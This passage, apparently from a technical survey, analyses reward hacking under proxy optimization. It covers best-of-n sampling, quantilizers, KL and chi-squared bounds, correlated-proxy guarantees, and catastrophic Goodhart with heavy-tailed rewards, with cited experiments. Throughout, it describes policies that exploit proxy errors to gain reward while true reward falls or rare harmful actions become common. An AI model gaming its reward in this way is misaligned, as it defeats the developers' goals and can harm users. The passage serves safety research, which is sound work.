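| 10,000 | 8.2 | 4,999 | 1% | 7.1% | 64% |

Best-of-100 has a KL divergence of about 3.6 nats from the reference and takes the harmful action at most 0.01% of the time, but another policy with the same KL divergence could take it 31% of the time. A developer who knows only a trained model's KL divergence can therefore infer much less about rare harms than one who knows that the output came from best-of-100. Gao and colleagues reached about 10 nats in a best-of-n experiment with roughly 60,000 samples. That many samples limits the harmful action to about 6% of the time, whereas a KL limit of 10 nats would allow it 76% of the time.

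A 0.01-quantilizer has the same cap as best-of-100 sampling, but its KL divergence can be higher, reaching 4.6 nats. This is because it always picks from the top 1% of responses, while best-of-100 has a 37% chance of drawing none of them and returning a lower-ranked response.

### How true reward changes with n

The cap shows how much damage a larger n could do. How much it actually does depends on the proxy's errors. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measured these errors by ε, the root-mean-square difference between proxy and true reward on the reference's own responses. They compared best-of-n with a better policy and bounded its shortfall in true reward. For rewards between 0 and 1, and ignoring constant factors, the bound is

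$$\frac{C\,\log(1/\varepsilon)}{n} + \sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon$$

once n is somewhat larger than $C$. Here $C$ is the average probability ratio of the better policy relative to the reference. It is large when the reference rarely produces good responses. The first term shrinks as more samples make it likelier that a good response is among them, while the second grows as more samples turn up responses that the proxy overrates.

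The second term follows from the ratio cap. Squared error is never negative, so its average can grow at most n-fold, from ε² under the reference to nε² under best-of-n. The average error under best-of-n is therefore at most √n times ε. With an ε of 0.01, the proxy could overstate the true reward of best-of-100's answers by up to 0.1 on average. At n = 10,000 the limit is 1, the whole range of the reward. Huang and colleagues constructed cases in which the shortfall does grow this fast, apart from logarithmic factors.

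The experiments used the language model Phi-3-Mini as the reference and generated 20,000 responses to each prompt. They then applied best-of-8,192 with four reward models to school mathematics problems (GSM8K), mathematics and chemistry questions from MMLU, and harder mathematics problems (MATH). The table gives the percentage change in accuracy from the reference.

| Reward model | Parameters | GSM8K | MMLU | MATH |
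|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6 | −5.6 | +3.3 |
| GEMMA-RM | 2 billion | +4.1 | +7.6 | +15.4 |
| LLAMA-RM | 3 billion | +12.1 | +25.4 | +41.7 |
| ARMO-RM | 7 billion | +13.1 | +16.2 | +21.7 |

Every result in the table has the same ratio cap of 8,192 and the same KL bound of 8 nats, which limit the possible loss. With the weakest reward model, the selected answers on GSM8K were worse than the reference's. The MMLU loss has a margin of error of 5.5 and could be close to zero. With the stronger reward models, accuracy rose on all three tasks, so whether there was a loss depended on the quality of the proxy.

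Huang and colleagues propose an alternative that limits the distance with a ratio cap that stays the same however many samples are drawn. Their algorithm accepts responses at random, with a probability that depends on the proxy reward. On GSM8K with the weakest reward model, the change was +0.9% instead of −5.6%. With the stronger reward models, the algorithm did about as well as best-of-n, and many of the differences were not statistically significant.

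Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, studied when true reward begins to decline. In one experiment, they generated 60,000 responses to a single summarization prompt and made the proxy agree with the true reward except among the proxy's highest-scoring responses, where they reversed the relationship. As n increased, true reward under best-of-n rose and then fell. When the reversal affected only the top 5% of responses, a softer selection rule achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n from about n = 50 onwards. At n = 50, best-of-n has a 92% chance of picking a response from the faulty 5%.

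They also ran a less artificial experiment, with 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. They used a gold reward model as the true reward and trained small proxy models on 10,000 to 80,000 of its preferences, with or without 25% label noise. In some runs, the true reward peaked and then fell as the number of samples grew. When the proxy always conflicted with the true reward, the best choice was the reference itself. Khalaf and colleagues offer a method for finding the peak, but it needs a set of responses with known true rewards.

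They state a theorem that true reward under best-of-n either moves in one direction as n grows or has exactly one turning point. As stated, the theorem is too general, because it covers any bounded, non-negative true reward. Suppose the true reward is 1 for responses between the 90th and 99.9th percentiles of the proxy ranking and for the top one in a million, and 0 for all others. Average true reward then rises from about 0.10 at n = 1 to 0.95 at n = 50, falls to 0.01 at n = 10,000, and rises again to almost 1 at n = 10 million.

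*Whether or Where?* (2026) gives a condition under which true reward peaks only once as samples are added. The condition is that average true reward, plotted against percentile in the proxy ranking, rises to a single peak and then falls. Once an extra sample fails to help, no later sample will help either, because each additional sample shifts weight from the rising part of this curve to the falling part. A developer who measures true reward can then stop at the first decline. The condition can fail for an average over prompts, for instance when easy prompts peak early and hard ones late.

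A proxy can work well on typical answers and still fail among the highest scores. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) analyses best-of-n as a competition between the highest-scoring correct answers and the highest-scoring incorrect ones. If scores are normally distributed, true performance can fall when the incorrect answers have the larger variance. For example, suppose half the answers are correct. Their scores have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, while the incorrect answers' scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. Correct answers are then about three times as common as incorrect ones among scores above 2, but incorrect answers are over 40 times as common among scores above 6.

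Safety filters can have the same weakness. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) analyses a system that draws n responses, discards those that a safety model rejects, and returns the highest-scoring one left. Suppose 1% of the reference's responses are unsafe, pass the filter, and outscore every safe response. The system then returns an unsafe response about 63% of the time at n = 100 and 99% at n = 500. The ratio cap holds throughout, but a cap of 100 gives no protection against an outcome that starts at 1%, because it allows the probability to reach 100%. For an action that starts at one in a million, n would have to reach a million before the probability could rise to 63%.

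Some of the disagreement about best-of-n comes from different definitions of success. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) argues that best-of-n can be optimal when judged by win rate (how often its response beats a competing one) rather than by average true reward. It acknowledges that best-of-n remains vulnerable to overoptimization. Win rate is also a poor measure of safety, because a slightly worse answer and a lethal one each count as one loss.

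### Is a quantilizer just a limited optimizer?

One objection to quantilizers is that they are nearly equivalent to perfect optimizers with very short outputs. For a quantilizer with $q = 2^{-m}$, a list of about $2^m$ random draws from the reference will probably contain one from the top fraction $q$, and an optimizer can specify that draw's position in the list with about $m$ bits. Conversely, if the reference favours strategies with short descriptions, the best $m$-bit strategy has a reference probability of roughly $2^{-m}$, so the quantilizer will pick it or something that scores about as well. The two agents therefore achieve similar proxy rewards, give or take a constant number of bits. Someone who wouldn't trust a superintelligent optimizer with 20 bits of output might conclude that the corresponding quantilizer is no safer.

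This equivalence applies to proxy reward, not cost. The optimizer may choose the same action every time, giving it a probability of 1 however rare it was under the reference, while the quantilizer has to spread its choices over the whole top fraction. But the objection is good when $q$ is very small. Twenty bits correspond to a $q$ of about one in a million, so the cap allows our harmful action to become almost certain. A 0.01-quantilizer corresponds to fewer than 7 bits and keeps that action's probability at or below 0.01%.

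### Many small choices

The cap weakens quickly if an agent applies it to each step separately. With a cap of $1/q$ per step, the ratio for a sequence of T steps can grow to $(1/q)^T$. Suppose a disaster requires six particular actions in a row, and the reference takes each one time in ten, so it completes the sequence one time in a million. An agent that 0.1-quantilizes every step could complete it every time, while an agent that 0.1-quantilizes whole six-step plans would complete it at most once in 100,000 attempts.

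Best-of-n has the same problem when it is applied one sentence at a time. If a chatbot writes ten sentences and chooses each by best-of-4, it draws only 40 sentences, but the ratio for the whole response can be as high as 4¹⁰, or about a million. Choosing among 40 complete responses would keep the ratio to at most 40. Wachi and colleagues restrict their results to complete, independent samples, which excludes step-by-step methods such as beam search.

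Quantilizing each step separately keeps the total expected harm to at most $1/q$ times the reference's if the total is the sum of each step's own harm and earlier choices don't change later situations. However, steps that are harmless individually can be harmful in combination. Imagine a trading agent that buys or sells one share each minute, with a reference that does either with equal probability. Another computer records each trade as a 0 or a 1, and after a million minutes runs the resulting file as a program. A 0.5-quantilizer at most doubles the probability of any single trade, yet it could write any program.

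Capping how often the policy visits each state, rather than how often it takes each action, avoids some of these failures. For a known environment with finitely many states, an efficient algorithm can find the policy with the best guaranteed result under this approach. But the states have to include everything the harm depends on. In the trading example, they would have to include the contents of the file, so the number of possible states would double every minute.

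### When good plans are rare too

A ratio cap limits good outcomes as much as bad ones. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) calculates that when true rewards are normally distributed, choosing among n responses has an expected gain of at most √(2 log n) standard deviations, even with a perfect proxy. Going from 100 responses to 10,000 raises the actual expected gain from about 2.5 standard deviations to 3.9, but makes the cap on rare harms 100 times looser.

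The trade-off is worse for tasks that the reference can hardly do. Huang and colleagues prove that any method of choosing responses with an imperfect reward model will, in the worst case, fall short of the better policy by at least ε√C/4. This bound holds however much computation the method uses, and it rises as good responses become rarer under the reference.

Suppose the reference produces a working plan one time in a thousand. To have an even chance of success, a quantilizer needs a $q$ of 0.002 or less. At 0.002, the probability of the one-in-a-million harmful action can rise to at most 0.05%. If the reference instead produces a working plan one time in a billion, $q$ has to be at most two in a billion. The cap then places no limit on the harmful action, because the reference already produces that action 1,000 times as often as a working plan.

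## Loss bounds from proxy correlation and chi-squared distance

A ratio cap works for any proxy, so it can only limit how much harm grows. A developer who also knows how well the proxy tracks the true reward on the reference policy's behaviour can sometimes prove that a new policy is better than the reference. The proof uses chi-squared divergence as the distance between the two policies.

### A proxy that correlates with the goal

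A definition of reward hacking must specify which scores count as proxies. If a company trained a chatbot on the true reward with its sign reversed, the true reward would fall, but this would not be reward hacking because the reversed score was never a stand-in for the goal. Laidlaw and colleagues want to exclude such cases without making the requirements for a proxy too strict. One earlier definition in effect allowed only proxies that equal the true reward up to scaling. Another line of work assumed that the two rewards never differ by more than a fixed amount, which Laidlaw and colleagues found to be false in many realistic cases.

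They require a correlation instead. Take the reference policy's own behaviour, and rescale the proxy reward and the true reward so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 there. Call the rescaled rewards $P$ and $T$. The proxy is r-correlated if

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[P\,T] = r, \qquad r > 0$$

The average is over prompts and responses for a chatbot that answers once, and over the occupancy measure for an agent that acts over many steps. The two rewards may differ by any amount in cases that the reference rarely or never reaches.

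As before, reward hacking means that a policy optimized for such a proxy has a lower average true reward than the reference.

### Deriving the bound

Let $G_P$ and $G_T$ be the new policy's gains over the reference in proxy reward and true reward, both in standard deviations. The main theorem of Laidlaw and colleagues is

$$G_T \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(G_P - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

To derive it, split the proxy into a true part and an error, $P = rT + E$. The error is uncorrelated with the true reward under the reference and has a mean of 0. Since $P$ has a variance of 1 and $rT$ has a variance of $r^2$, the error's variance is $1 - r^2$. Averaging over the new policy gives

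$$G_P = r\,G_T + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[E]$$

The proxy can therefore mislead only if the new policy favours cases with a high error. The error averages zero under the reference, so with $w$ as the probability ratio,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[E] = \sum_x \pi_0(x)\,(w(x)-1)\,E(x) \;\le\; \sqrt{\chi^2}\,\sqrt{1-r^2}$$

This is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which says that the average of a product is at most the product of its factors' root-mean-square values. Chi-squared divergence appears because it equals the average of $(w-1)^2$ under the reference distribution. Substituting the Cauchy–Schwarz bound into the previous equation and rearranging gives the theorem.

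A proxy with a lower correlation $r$ has a lower maximum guaranteed gain, even though the factor $1/r$ grows as $r$ falls. Laidlaw and colleagues show that the guaranteed gain never exceeds $(1-\sqrt{1-r^2})/r$ times the square root of the chi-squared divergence. This multiplier is 0.5 at $r = 0.8$ and 0.15 at $r = 0.3$.

Sometimes the guarantee is useless even though both rewards could improve. Laidlaw and colleagues construct an example for every r between 0 and 1. At r = 0.5, the agent faces one of two situations at random, the first twice as often as the second, and its choice matters only in the first. The reference makes the better choice half the time. An agent that always makes it gains 0.41 standard deviations in proxy reward and 0.82 in true reward, but the theorem guarantees only that true reward won't fall by more than 0.60. Three quarters of the proxy's variance comes from which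 situation the agent is in, which the agent can't change. Something similar could happen with a reward model that scores some prompts higher than others regardless of the answer.

### The exact worst case

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* derives the lowest true gain that is consistent with a given correlation, proxy gain and chi-squared divergence:

$$G_T \;\ge\; r\,G_P - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - G_P^2}$$

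The paper's proof uses Lagrange multipliers, but splitting the true reward instead of the proxy gives the same result. The true reward is $T = rP + F$, where $F$ is uncorrelated with the proxy and has variance $1 - r^2$. Similarly, $w - 1$ is the sum of $G_P P$ and a remainder with mean square $\chi^2 - G_P^2$. The $G_P P$ term doesn't affect the average of $F$, because $F$ and $P$ are uncorrelated. By Cauchy–Schwarz, the remainder changes that average by at most $\sqrt{(1 - r^2)(\chi^2 - G_P^2)}$.

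If $F$ is lowest exactly where the remainder is highest, the true gain equals the bound. No better guarantee can follow from the same three numbers. However, the two bounds become positive at the same point, when

$$G_P > \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}$$

The newer bound gives a larger guaranteed gain for policies that are guaranteed to improve, and a smaller maximum loss for the rest. But it doesn't prove an improvement for any policy where the older bound didn't.

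If the probability ratio increases linearly with the proxy reward, the remainder is zero and the guaranteed gain is the full $r\,G_P$. For policies trained with a KL penalty, the ratio increases exponentially with the proxy reward, and the remainder grows quickly as β shrinks. With r = 0.8 and a normally distributed proxy, the guaranteed gain for such a policy becomes negative when its KL divergence from the reference exceeds about 0.9 nats.

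### Best-of-n with a correlation of 0.8

The guarantee for best-of-n sampling lasts longer because the probability ratio can't exceed n. Suppose again that r is 0.8 and that proxy rewards are normally distributed under the reference. The proxy gain is the expected maximum of n normal draws, and the chi-squared divergence is $(n-1)^2/(2n-1)$, as before. The last column shows the result if the proxy and the true reward were jointly normal.

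| n | Proxy gain | Chi-squared divergence | Guaranteed true gain | True gain if jointly normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.8 | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 9.3 | 0.05 | 1.49 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 49 | −1.9 | 2.0 |

The guaranteed gain is highest at n = 5 and stays positive up to n = 21, where the distribution is about 2.1 nats from the reference. A correlation of 0.5 would guarantee a gain only up to n = 5, and a correlation of 0.9 would raise that limit into the fifties.

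The −1.9 is a worst case, not a forecast. A correlation of 0.8 can't rule out a loss of 1.9 standard deviations, although the same policy gains 2.0 in the jointly normal case. For the policy to lose 1.9, the true reward would have to rise with the proxy up to about the 96th percentile, then drop steeply, falling below the reference's average for roughly the top 1.4% of responses. At the 99.9th percentile, it would be about 5 standard deviations below average. Best-of-100 picks a response from that top 1.4% about three times in four.

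This is extremal Goodhart within the reference's own range of behaviour, and the overall correlation of 0.8 hides it. But a developer could look for it in a sample of 1,000 responses with known true rewards. About 14 would come from the bad region, which is probably enough to notice a reversal this steep.

### Training against the worst case

Both bounds can serve as training objectives. Laidlaw and colleagues subtract a multiple of the square root of chi-squared divergence from the proxy reward, a method they call occupancy-regularized policy optimization (ORPO). *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* instead trains the agent to maximize the exact worst case and calls this max-min optimization.

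The paper compares the methods in five environments: merging traffic, pandemic restrictions, insulin doses for simulated patients, a small grid world where a robot waters tomatoes, and a chatbot. In the chatbot experiment, the proxy was a reward model with 70 million parameters, and one with 8 billion stood in for the true reward. The agents trained on the proxy alone. Since nobody knew the right r, the experimenters tried several values in each environment and chose one mainly by its worst-case results.

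The table gives measured true rewards, whose scales differ between environments, and the worst-case gain in standard deviations at the selected r.

| Environment | r | True reward, reference | True reward, ORPO | True reward, max-min | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.3 | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | 0.7 | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 | −5.3 million | −63 |
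| Insulin | 0.9 | −79,700 | −49,700 | −48,200 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomatoes | 0.4 | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Chatbot | 0.4 | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.8 | −0.1 |

Max-min training achieved a higher measured true reward than the reference in all five environments, while ORPO fell below the reference in the pandemic simulator. ORPO did better than max-min on traffic, tomatoes and the chatbot, so preparing for the worst case reduced performance in those three environments.

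None of the worst-case figures is positive, so none of these policies is guaranteed to be better than the reference. The traffic agent improved commutes in the simulator, but its worst-case figure was 268 standard deviations below the reference. Copying the reference has a worst case of exactly zero, so a perfect optimizer of the max-min objective would never end below zero. The trained agents did, even though three of them started from the reference. Presumably the training failed to find the optimum, or its estimates of the distance were poor.

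Estimating the distance is difficult when an agent can reach a huge number of situations. Both methods train a classifier to tell the new policy's behaviour from the reference's, then convert its output into a probability ratio. In the original ORPO code, the classifier's loss in the traffic environment stayed near 1.4, the same as guessing. With many more training steps, the loss fell below 0.2, and ORPO's worst case improved from −19,600 to −13,500.

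The results also depended heavily on r. For each of the four environments outside the chatbot experiment, the paper reports max-min training at nine values of r, from 0.1 to 0.9. The measured true reward ended below the reference's in 23 of these 36 settings. Training with r = 0.1 should produce the most cautious agent, since it relies least on the proxy, but that agent did worse than the reference in all four environments.

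A variant of the method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and acceleration, with unknown nonnegative weights. This rules out strangely shaped rewards, and the worst case became positive, at 0.20 for traffic and 0.65 for the pandemic. When the experimenters evaluated the same agents using the true reward's features, some of which the training had left out, the figures fell to −0.12 and −0.17. For the pandemic agent, the missing feature was the political cost of restrictions.

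### Learning from limited preference data

The correlation bounds take the proxy as given. Huang and colleagues, who argued that KL regularization is too weak, instead studied a reward model learned from a fixed set of human comparisons between responses from the reference policy. They asked whether overoptimization happens because the data contain too little information or because algorithms use it badly. They concluded that, for standard KL-based methods, the algorithm is at least part of the cause.

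Suppose the reward model has a root-mean-square error of ε on responses from the reference policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its average error under a new policy is at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{1+\chi^2}$, where $\chi^2$ is the new policy's chi-squared divergence from the reference. The possible error grows with the square root of the divergence, while a chi-squared penalty grows in direct proportion to it and eventually exceeds the error. If the penalty is β/2 times the divergence, then for any policy the penalized proxy can overstate the true reward by at most about $\varepsilon + \varepsilon^2/(2\beta)$.

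A KL penalty does not give this assurance. A policy with a KL divergence of only 1 nat from the reference can have a chi-squared divergence of about 9,000, as in the one-in-a-million example, and the reward model's average error could then be 95 times ε.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with four actions. With 1,000 labelled comparisons, the example works out like this:

- A safe action has a true reward of 0.5, and the reference takes it half the time.
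- A rare good action has a true reward of 1, and a rare worthless action has a true reward of 0. The reference takes each one time in 2,000.
- A common action, also worthless, makes up the rest.

There is about a 14% chance that neither rare action appears in the data. In that case, if the developer knows only that one of the two is good, the fitted reward model may swap their rewards. The next table shows the effect of this swap under a KL penalty of strength β, with and without an added chi-squared penalty of strength β/2.

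| β | Rare worthless action, KL only | True reward, KL only | Rare worthless action, with chi-squared | True reward, with chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 2.6% | 0.47 | 0.2% | 0.43 |
| 0.10 | 13% | 0.43 | 0.3% | 0.48 |
| 0.05 | 96% | 0.02 | 0.5% | 0.50 |

The reference's true reward is 0.25, so at β = 0.05 the KL-trained policy does much worse than the model it started from. With the chi-squared penalty, a smaller β moves the policy towards the safe action and barely increases the probability of the worthless one. A KL penalty also works quite well here if β is about 0.15. Huang and colleagues give a more elaborate construction in which KL regularization fails for every β.

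Their algorithm, chi-squared preference optimization, modifies direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that does not train a separate reward model. DPO instead inverts the exponential formula for the best KL-penalized policy and treats β times the logarithm of a response's probability ratio $w$ as its reward, up to a constant that cancels in comparisons. Training adjusts the policy until these implied rewards fit the human choices. The new algorithm replaces $\log w$ with $w + \log w$, which corresponds to using both the KL and chi-squared penalties, and it clips extreme differences between implied rewards. The KL term remains because a pure chi-squared penalty can reduce a response's probability to zero, in which case the formula can't be inverted.

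Huang and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is nearly as good as any competing policy that the data cover well. For n comparisons, the shortfall is roughly proportional to $\sqrt{C/n}$, where $C$ is one plus the competitor's chi-squared divergence from the reference. The constant factor omitted here grows exponentially with the range of rewards, and the best β depends on the unknown $C$. The theorem assumes that the model can represent the ideal policy, that each response has a reward, and that people's choices depend on the difference between two rewards. Real preferences might be circular, with people preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can achieve a comparable guarantee for preferences of this more general kind.

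They tested the algorithm on summarizing text, with a reference model of about 1 billion parameters and GPT-4o as the judge. The table shows how often each method's summaries beat a baseline, averaged over three runs. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| β | Epochs | Chi-squared method (%) | DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
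| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

At the usual setting of β = 0.05 and one epoch, the methods perform about equally. DPO gets worse with longer training and collapses when β is smaller. The chi-squared method is much steadier, although it also gets worse after four epochs at the larger β.

At the same β, the chi-squared method stayed much closer to the reference, even in KL divergence. The compared policies were therefore at different distances from the reference, and part of the method's advantage may come from a stronger penalty. The experiment is good evidence that the new method tolerates a badly chosen β, but weaker evidence that chi-squared regularization beats a well-tuned KL penalty.

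### What a measured correlation can miss

A developer needs to know r to use the correlation bounds, and measuring it requires true rewards for a sample of the reference's behaviour. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* acknowledges that there is no principled way to choose r without them, and suggests using the lower end of a confidence interval when they are available. If 100 labelled responses show a correlation of 0.8, the usual 95% interval is about 0.72 to 0.86. At the lower end, the guaranteed gain for best-of-5 is still about 0.38 standard deviations, but for best-of-20 it drops from 0.05 to about −0.34.

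A confidence interval doesn't help with harms too rare to appear in the sample. Suppose the proxy has a correlation of 0.8 with the true reward on ordinary responses, whose true rewards have a standard deviation of 1 unit. Suppose also that the one-in-a-million harmful action lowers the true reward by 10,000 units, while the proxy gives it an average score. Including this action raises the standard deviation of the true reward to about 10 units and lowers the correlation to 0.08. If the proxy is normally distributed, the bound then doesn't guarantee a gain for best-of-n at any n. But a developer who checks a few thousand responses will almost certainly miss the action and still believe that r is 0.8.

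If the action reduces true reward by only 50 units, it hardly affects the correlation, and the bound calculated from r = 0.8 is nearly right. Even then, the bound applies only to the average true reward, and the harmful action could still become much more common.

The theorems also assume that the new policy does nothing that has zero probability under the reference. If it does, the correlation doesn't limit the loss, and the true reward could be arbitrarily bad. In the traffic experiment, the ORPO agent spent about 0.04% of its time in cases that the classifier identified as new, and the worst-case figures exclude these cases. The classifier found none in the pandemic and insulin experiments, possibly because it couldn't recognize them. Language models technically satisfy the assumption, but moving towards a response that the reference almost never gives makes the chi-squared divergence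 very large.

For this reason, the bounds are useful mainly when the reference policy is capable. Suppose the reference policy produces a working plan half the time, and the new policy always produces one, choosing among working plans in the same proportions as the reference. The chi-squared divergence is 1, and at r = 0.8 the bound guarantees an improvement if the proxy reward rises by more than 0.6 standard deviations. If the reference policy instead produces a working plan one time in a million, the divergence is about a million, and the proxy reward would have to rise by more than 600 standard deviations for the same guarantee.

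## KL distance and the tails of error and harm

Developers usually track KL divergence rather than chi-squared divergence. A KL limit can also restrict how far the average proxy reward or the average true reward moves. How well this works depends on how common extreme values of that reward are under the reference policy.

### Rewards with a limited range

Suppose a quantity $f$, such as the true reward, always lies in a range of width $R$. Pinsker's inequality limits the change in its average:

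$$\left|\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[f] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[f]\right| \;\le\; R\,\sqrt{\frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)}{2}}$$

At a KL divergence of 0.02 nats, the shift is at most 10% of the range. At 2 nats, the limit is the whole range, so the inequality provides no useful limit. Gao and colleagues' experiment at 10 nats was far beyond that point.

Pinsker's inequality is nearly exact for an event that the reference produces half the time. A KL limit of 0.02 nats lets the probability of such an event rise to almost 60%, and a limit of 0.69 nats lets it become certain. For rare events, the inequality is much too pessimistic. Direct calculation shows that a limit of 0.02 nats lets the probability of a one-in-a-million harmful action rise to only about 0.29%.

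### Light-tailed rewards

Most reward models have no fixed range, so Mroueh uses a condition on the tails instead. A quantity is sub-Gaussian if its extreme values become rare at least as fast as those of some normal distribution. Formally, there is a σ such that, for every number λ,

$$\log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\!\left[e^{\lambda (f-\bar f)}\right] \le \frac{\lambda^2\sigma^2}{2}$$

where $\bar f$ is the average under the reference. The bound is then

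$$\left|\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[f] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[f]\right| \;\le\; \sqrt{2\sigma^2 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)}$$

We can derive the bound from the KL-penalized objective, which never exceeds β log $Z$. With $f - \bar f$ as the reward, the sub-Gaussian condition at λ = 1/β implies that β log $Z$ is at most σ²/(2β). The increase in $f$ is therefore at most $\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}} + \sigma^2/(2\beta)$ for every β, and minimizing over β gives the bound. The same argument with $-f$ bounds the decrease.

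| KL divergence (nats) | Largest shift, limited range | Largest shift, sub-Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 10% of the range | 0.2σ |
| 0.5 | 50% of the range | 1σ |
| 2 | no limit below the full range | 2σ |
| 10 | no limit below the full range | 4.5σ |

Mroueh applies the bound mainly to gains in proxy reward. The bound explains why researchers have seen these gains grow with the square root of KL divergence, and no algorithm can exceed it. It also applies to losses in true reward. If the true reward is sub-Gaussian with a σ of 1 unit, a policy 2 nats from the reference can average at most 2 units less true reward than the reference, however bad the proxy is.

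But σ can be much larger than the standard deviation. Suppose the true rewards of ordinary responses are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 unit, and the one-in-a-million harmful action lowers the true reward by 50 units. The action raises the standard deviation by about 0.1%, but it raises the smallest valid σ from 1 to about 9.5. At a KL distance of 1 nat, the bound on the loss rises from 1.4 units to about 13. As with a measured correlation, a sample of a few thousand responses would almost certainly not reveal the larger σ.

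For somewhat thicker tails, such as exponential ones, Mroueh adds a term proportional to the KL divergence to the limit. This makes the limit looser at large distances, but it still shrinks to zero as the policy approaches the reference.

### Unlimited proxy reward at almost no distance

A quantity is heavy-tailed if the probability $\bar F(x)$ that it exceeds $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential, meaning that $e^{sx}\bar F(x)$ grows without limit as $x$ increases, for every positive $s$. Power laws and lognormal distributions are heavy-tailed, while normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

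Kwa and colleagues prove that a KL limit places no ceiling at all on the average of a heavy-tailed quantity. Their construction goes as follows:

1. Choose a high threshold $t$ and a constant $c$.
2. Raise the probability of scoring above $t$ to $c/t$, without changing the relative odds among the outcomes up there.
3. Shrink the probability of everything else in proportion.

The average rises by roughly $c$ or more, since a probability of about $c/t$ has moved to scores above $t$. For large $t$, the KL divergence is at most about

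$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{1}{\bar F(t)}$$

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than any multiple of $t$, so the KL divergence goes to zero as the threshold rises.

For example, suppose that under the reference, the proxy reward exceeds $x$ with probability $1/x^3$ for $x \ge 1$, and that $c = 10$. In every row of the next table, the average proxy reward rises by about 15 units. The last column shows the KL divergence if the probability of exceeding $x$ were $e^{-x}$ instead, which is an exponential tail.

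| Threshold | Chance of exceeding it, reference | Chance, new policy | KL divergence, power law (nats) | KL divergence, exponential tail (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 10⁹ | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 0.01% | 0.0024 | 10.0 |
| 10 million | 1 in 10²¹ | 0.0001% | 0.00003 | 10.0 |

If $c$ grows slowly along with $t$, the average proxy reward goes to infinity while the KL divergence still goes to zero.

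The result carries over to language models because a model generates text one token at a time and the reward depends only on the finished text. For any distribution over finished texts, there is therefore a token-by-token policy that produces it. The construction changes the odds between two texts only if their rewards differ, so the KL divergence over texts is no larger than the KL divergence over rewards.

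A model with a maximum output length can write only finitely many texts, so its rewards have a maximum and can't strictly be heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues call a reward effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over that range.

The construction depends on enormous probability ratios. In the first row of the table, scores above the threshold become 10 million times more likely, which a ratio cap or a chi-squared limit would prevent. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for Rényi divergence in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*. Rényi divergence is a family of distances that includes KL divergence at order 1 and the logarithm of one plus chi-squared divergence at order 2. If the tail falls at least as fast as $e^{-x^\theta}$ for some positive θ, limiting the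 Rényi divergence of any order above 1 keeps the average finite. This covers some heavy tails but not power laws.

### What "catastrophic" means here

As Kwa and colleagues use the term, catastrophic Goodhart requires only that the policy's true reward end up no better than the reference policy's. They assume the true reward is light-tailed, so its average must return to the reference level as the KL divergence goes to zero. The policy in the table's second row copies the reference 99.99% of the time, so if the reference is harmless, the policy may not have done anything terrible.

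The outcome can get worse at a vanishing distance only if the true reward itself has a heavy tail on the downside. Kwa and colleagues leave the true reward undetermined in that case, but we can apply their construction to harm instead of proxy reward. If harm under the reference follows the same power law, it averages 1.5 units. A policy only 0.0024 nats away could average more than 16 units of harm, because it has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing harm above 100,000 units. A KL limit restricts the probability of such an event however heavy the tails are, but it can't restrict an average dominated by rare events of unlimited size.

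Optimizing the proxy leads to such a policy only if the proxy favours the most harmful outcomes. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where it does. In their example, the true goal is never positive, and its shortfall from zero follows an exponential distribution. The proxy's error averages zero and has the same variance at every value of the goal, but its tail is thicker where the goal is worse. As selection narrows to a smaller and smaller fraction of outcomes with the highest proxy scores, the average value of the goal falls to minus infinity.

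This loss requires unlimited optimization, because the goal in the example is light-tailed. Selecting the top fraction α puts the policy log(1/α) nats from the reference. At 10 nats, which corresponds to selecting about the top one in 22,000, no policy could bring the average goal below about −13.6, compared with −1 under the reference.

### Light-tailed errors

Kwa and colleagues also prove a positive result for a proxy reward $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true reward and $X$ is the error. If $V$ and $X$ are independent and light-tailed, and $V$ has no upper limit, the optimal KL-penalized policy's true reward grows without limit as β goes to zero.

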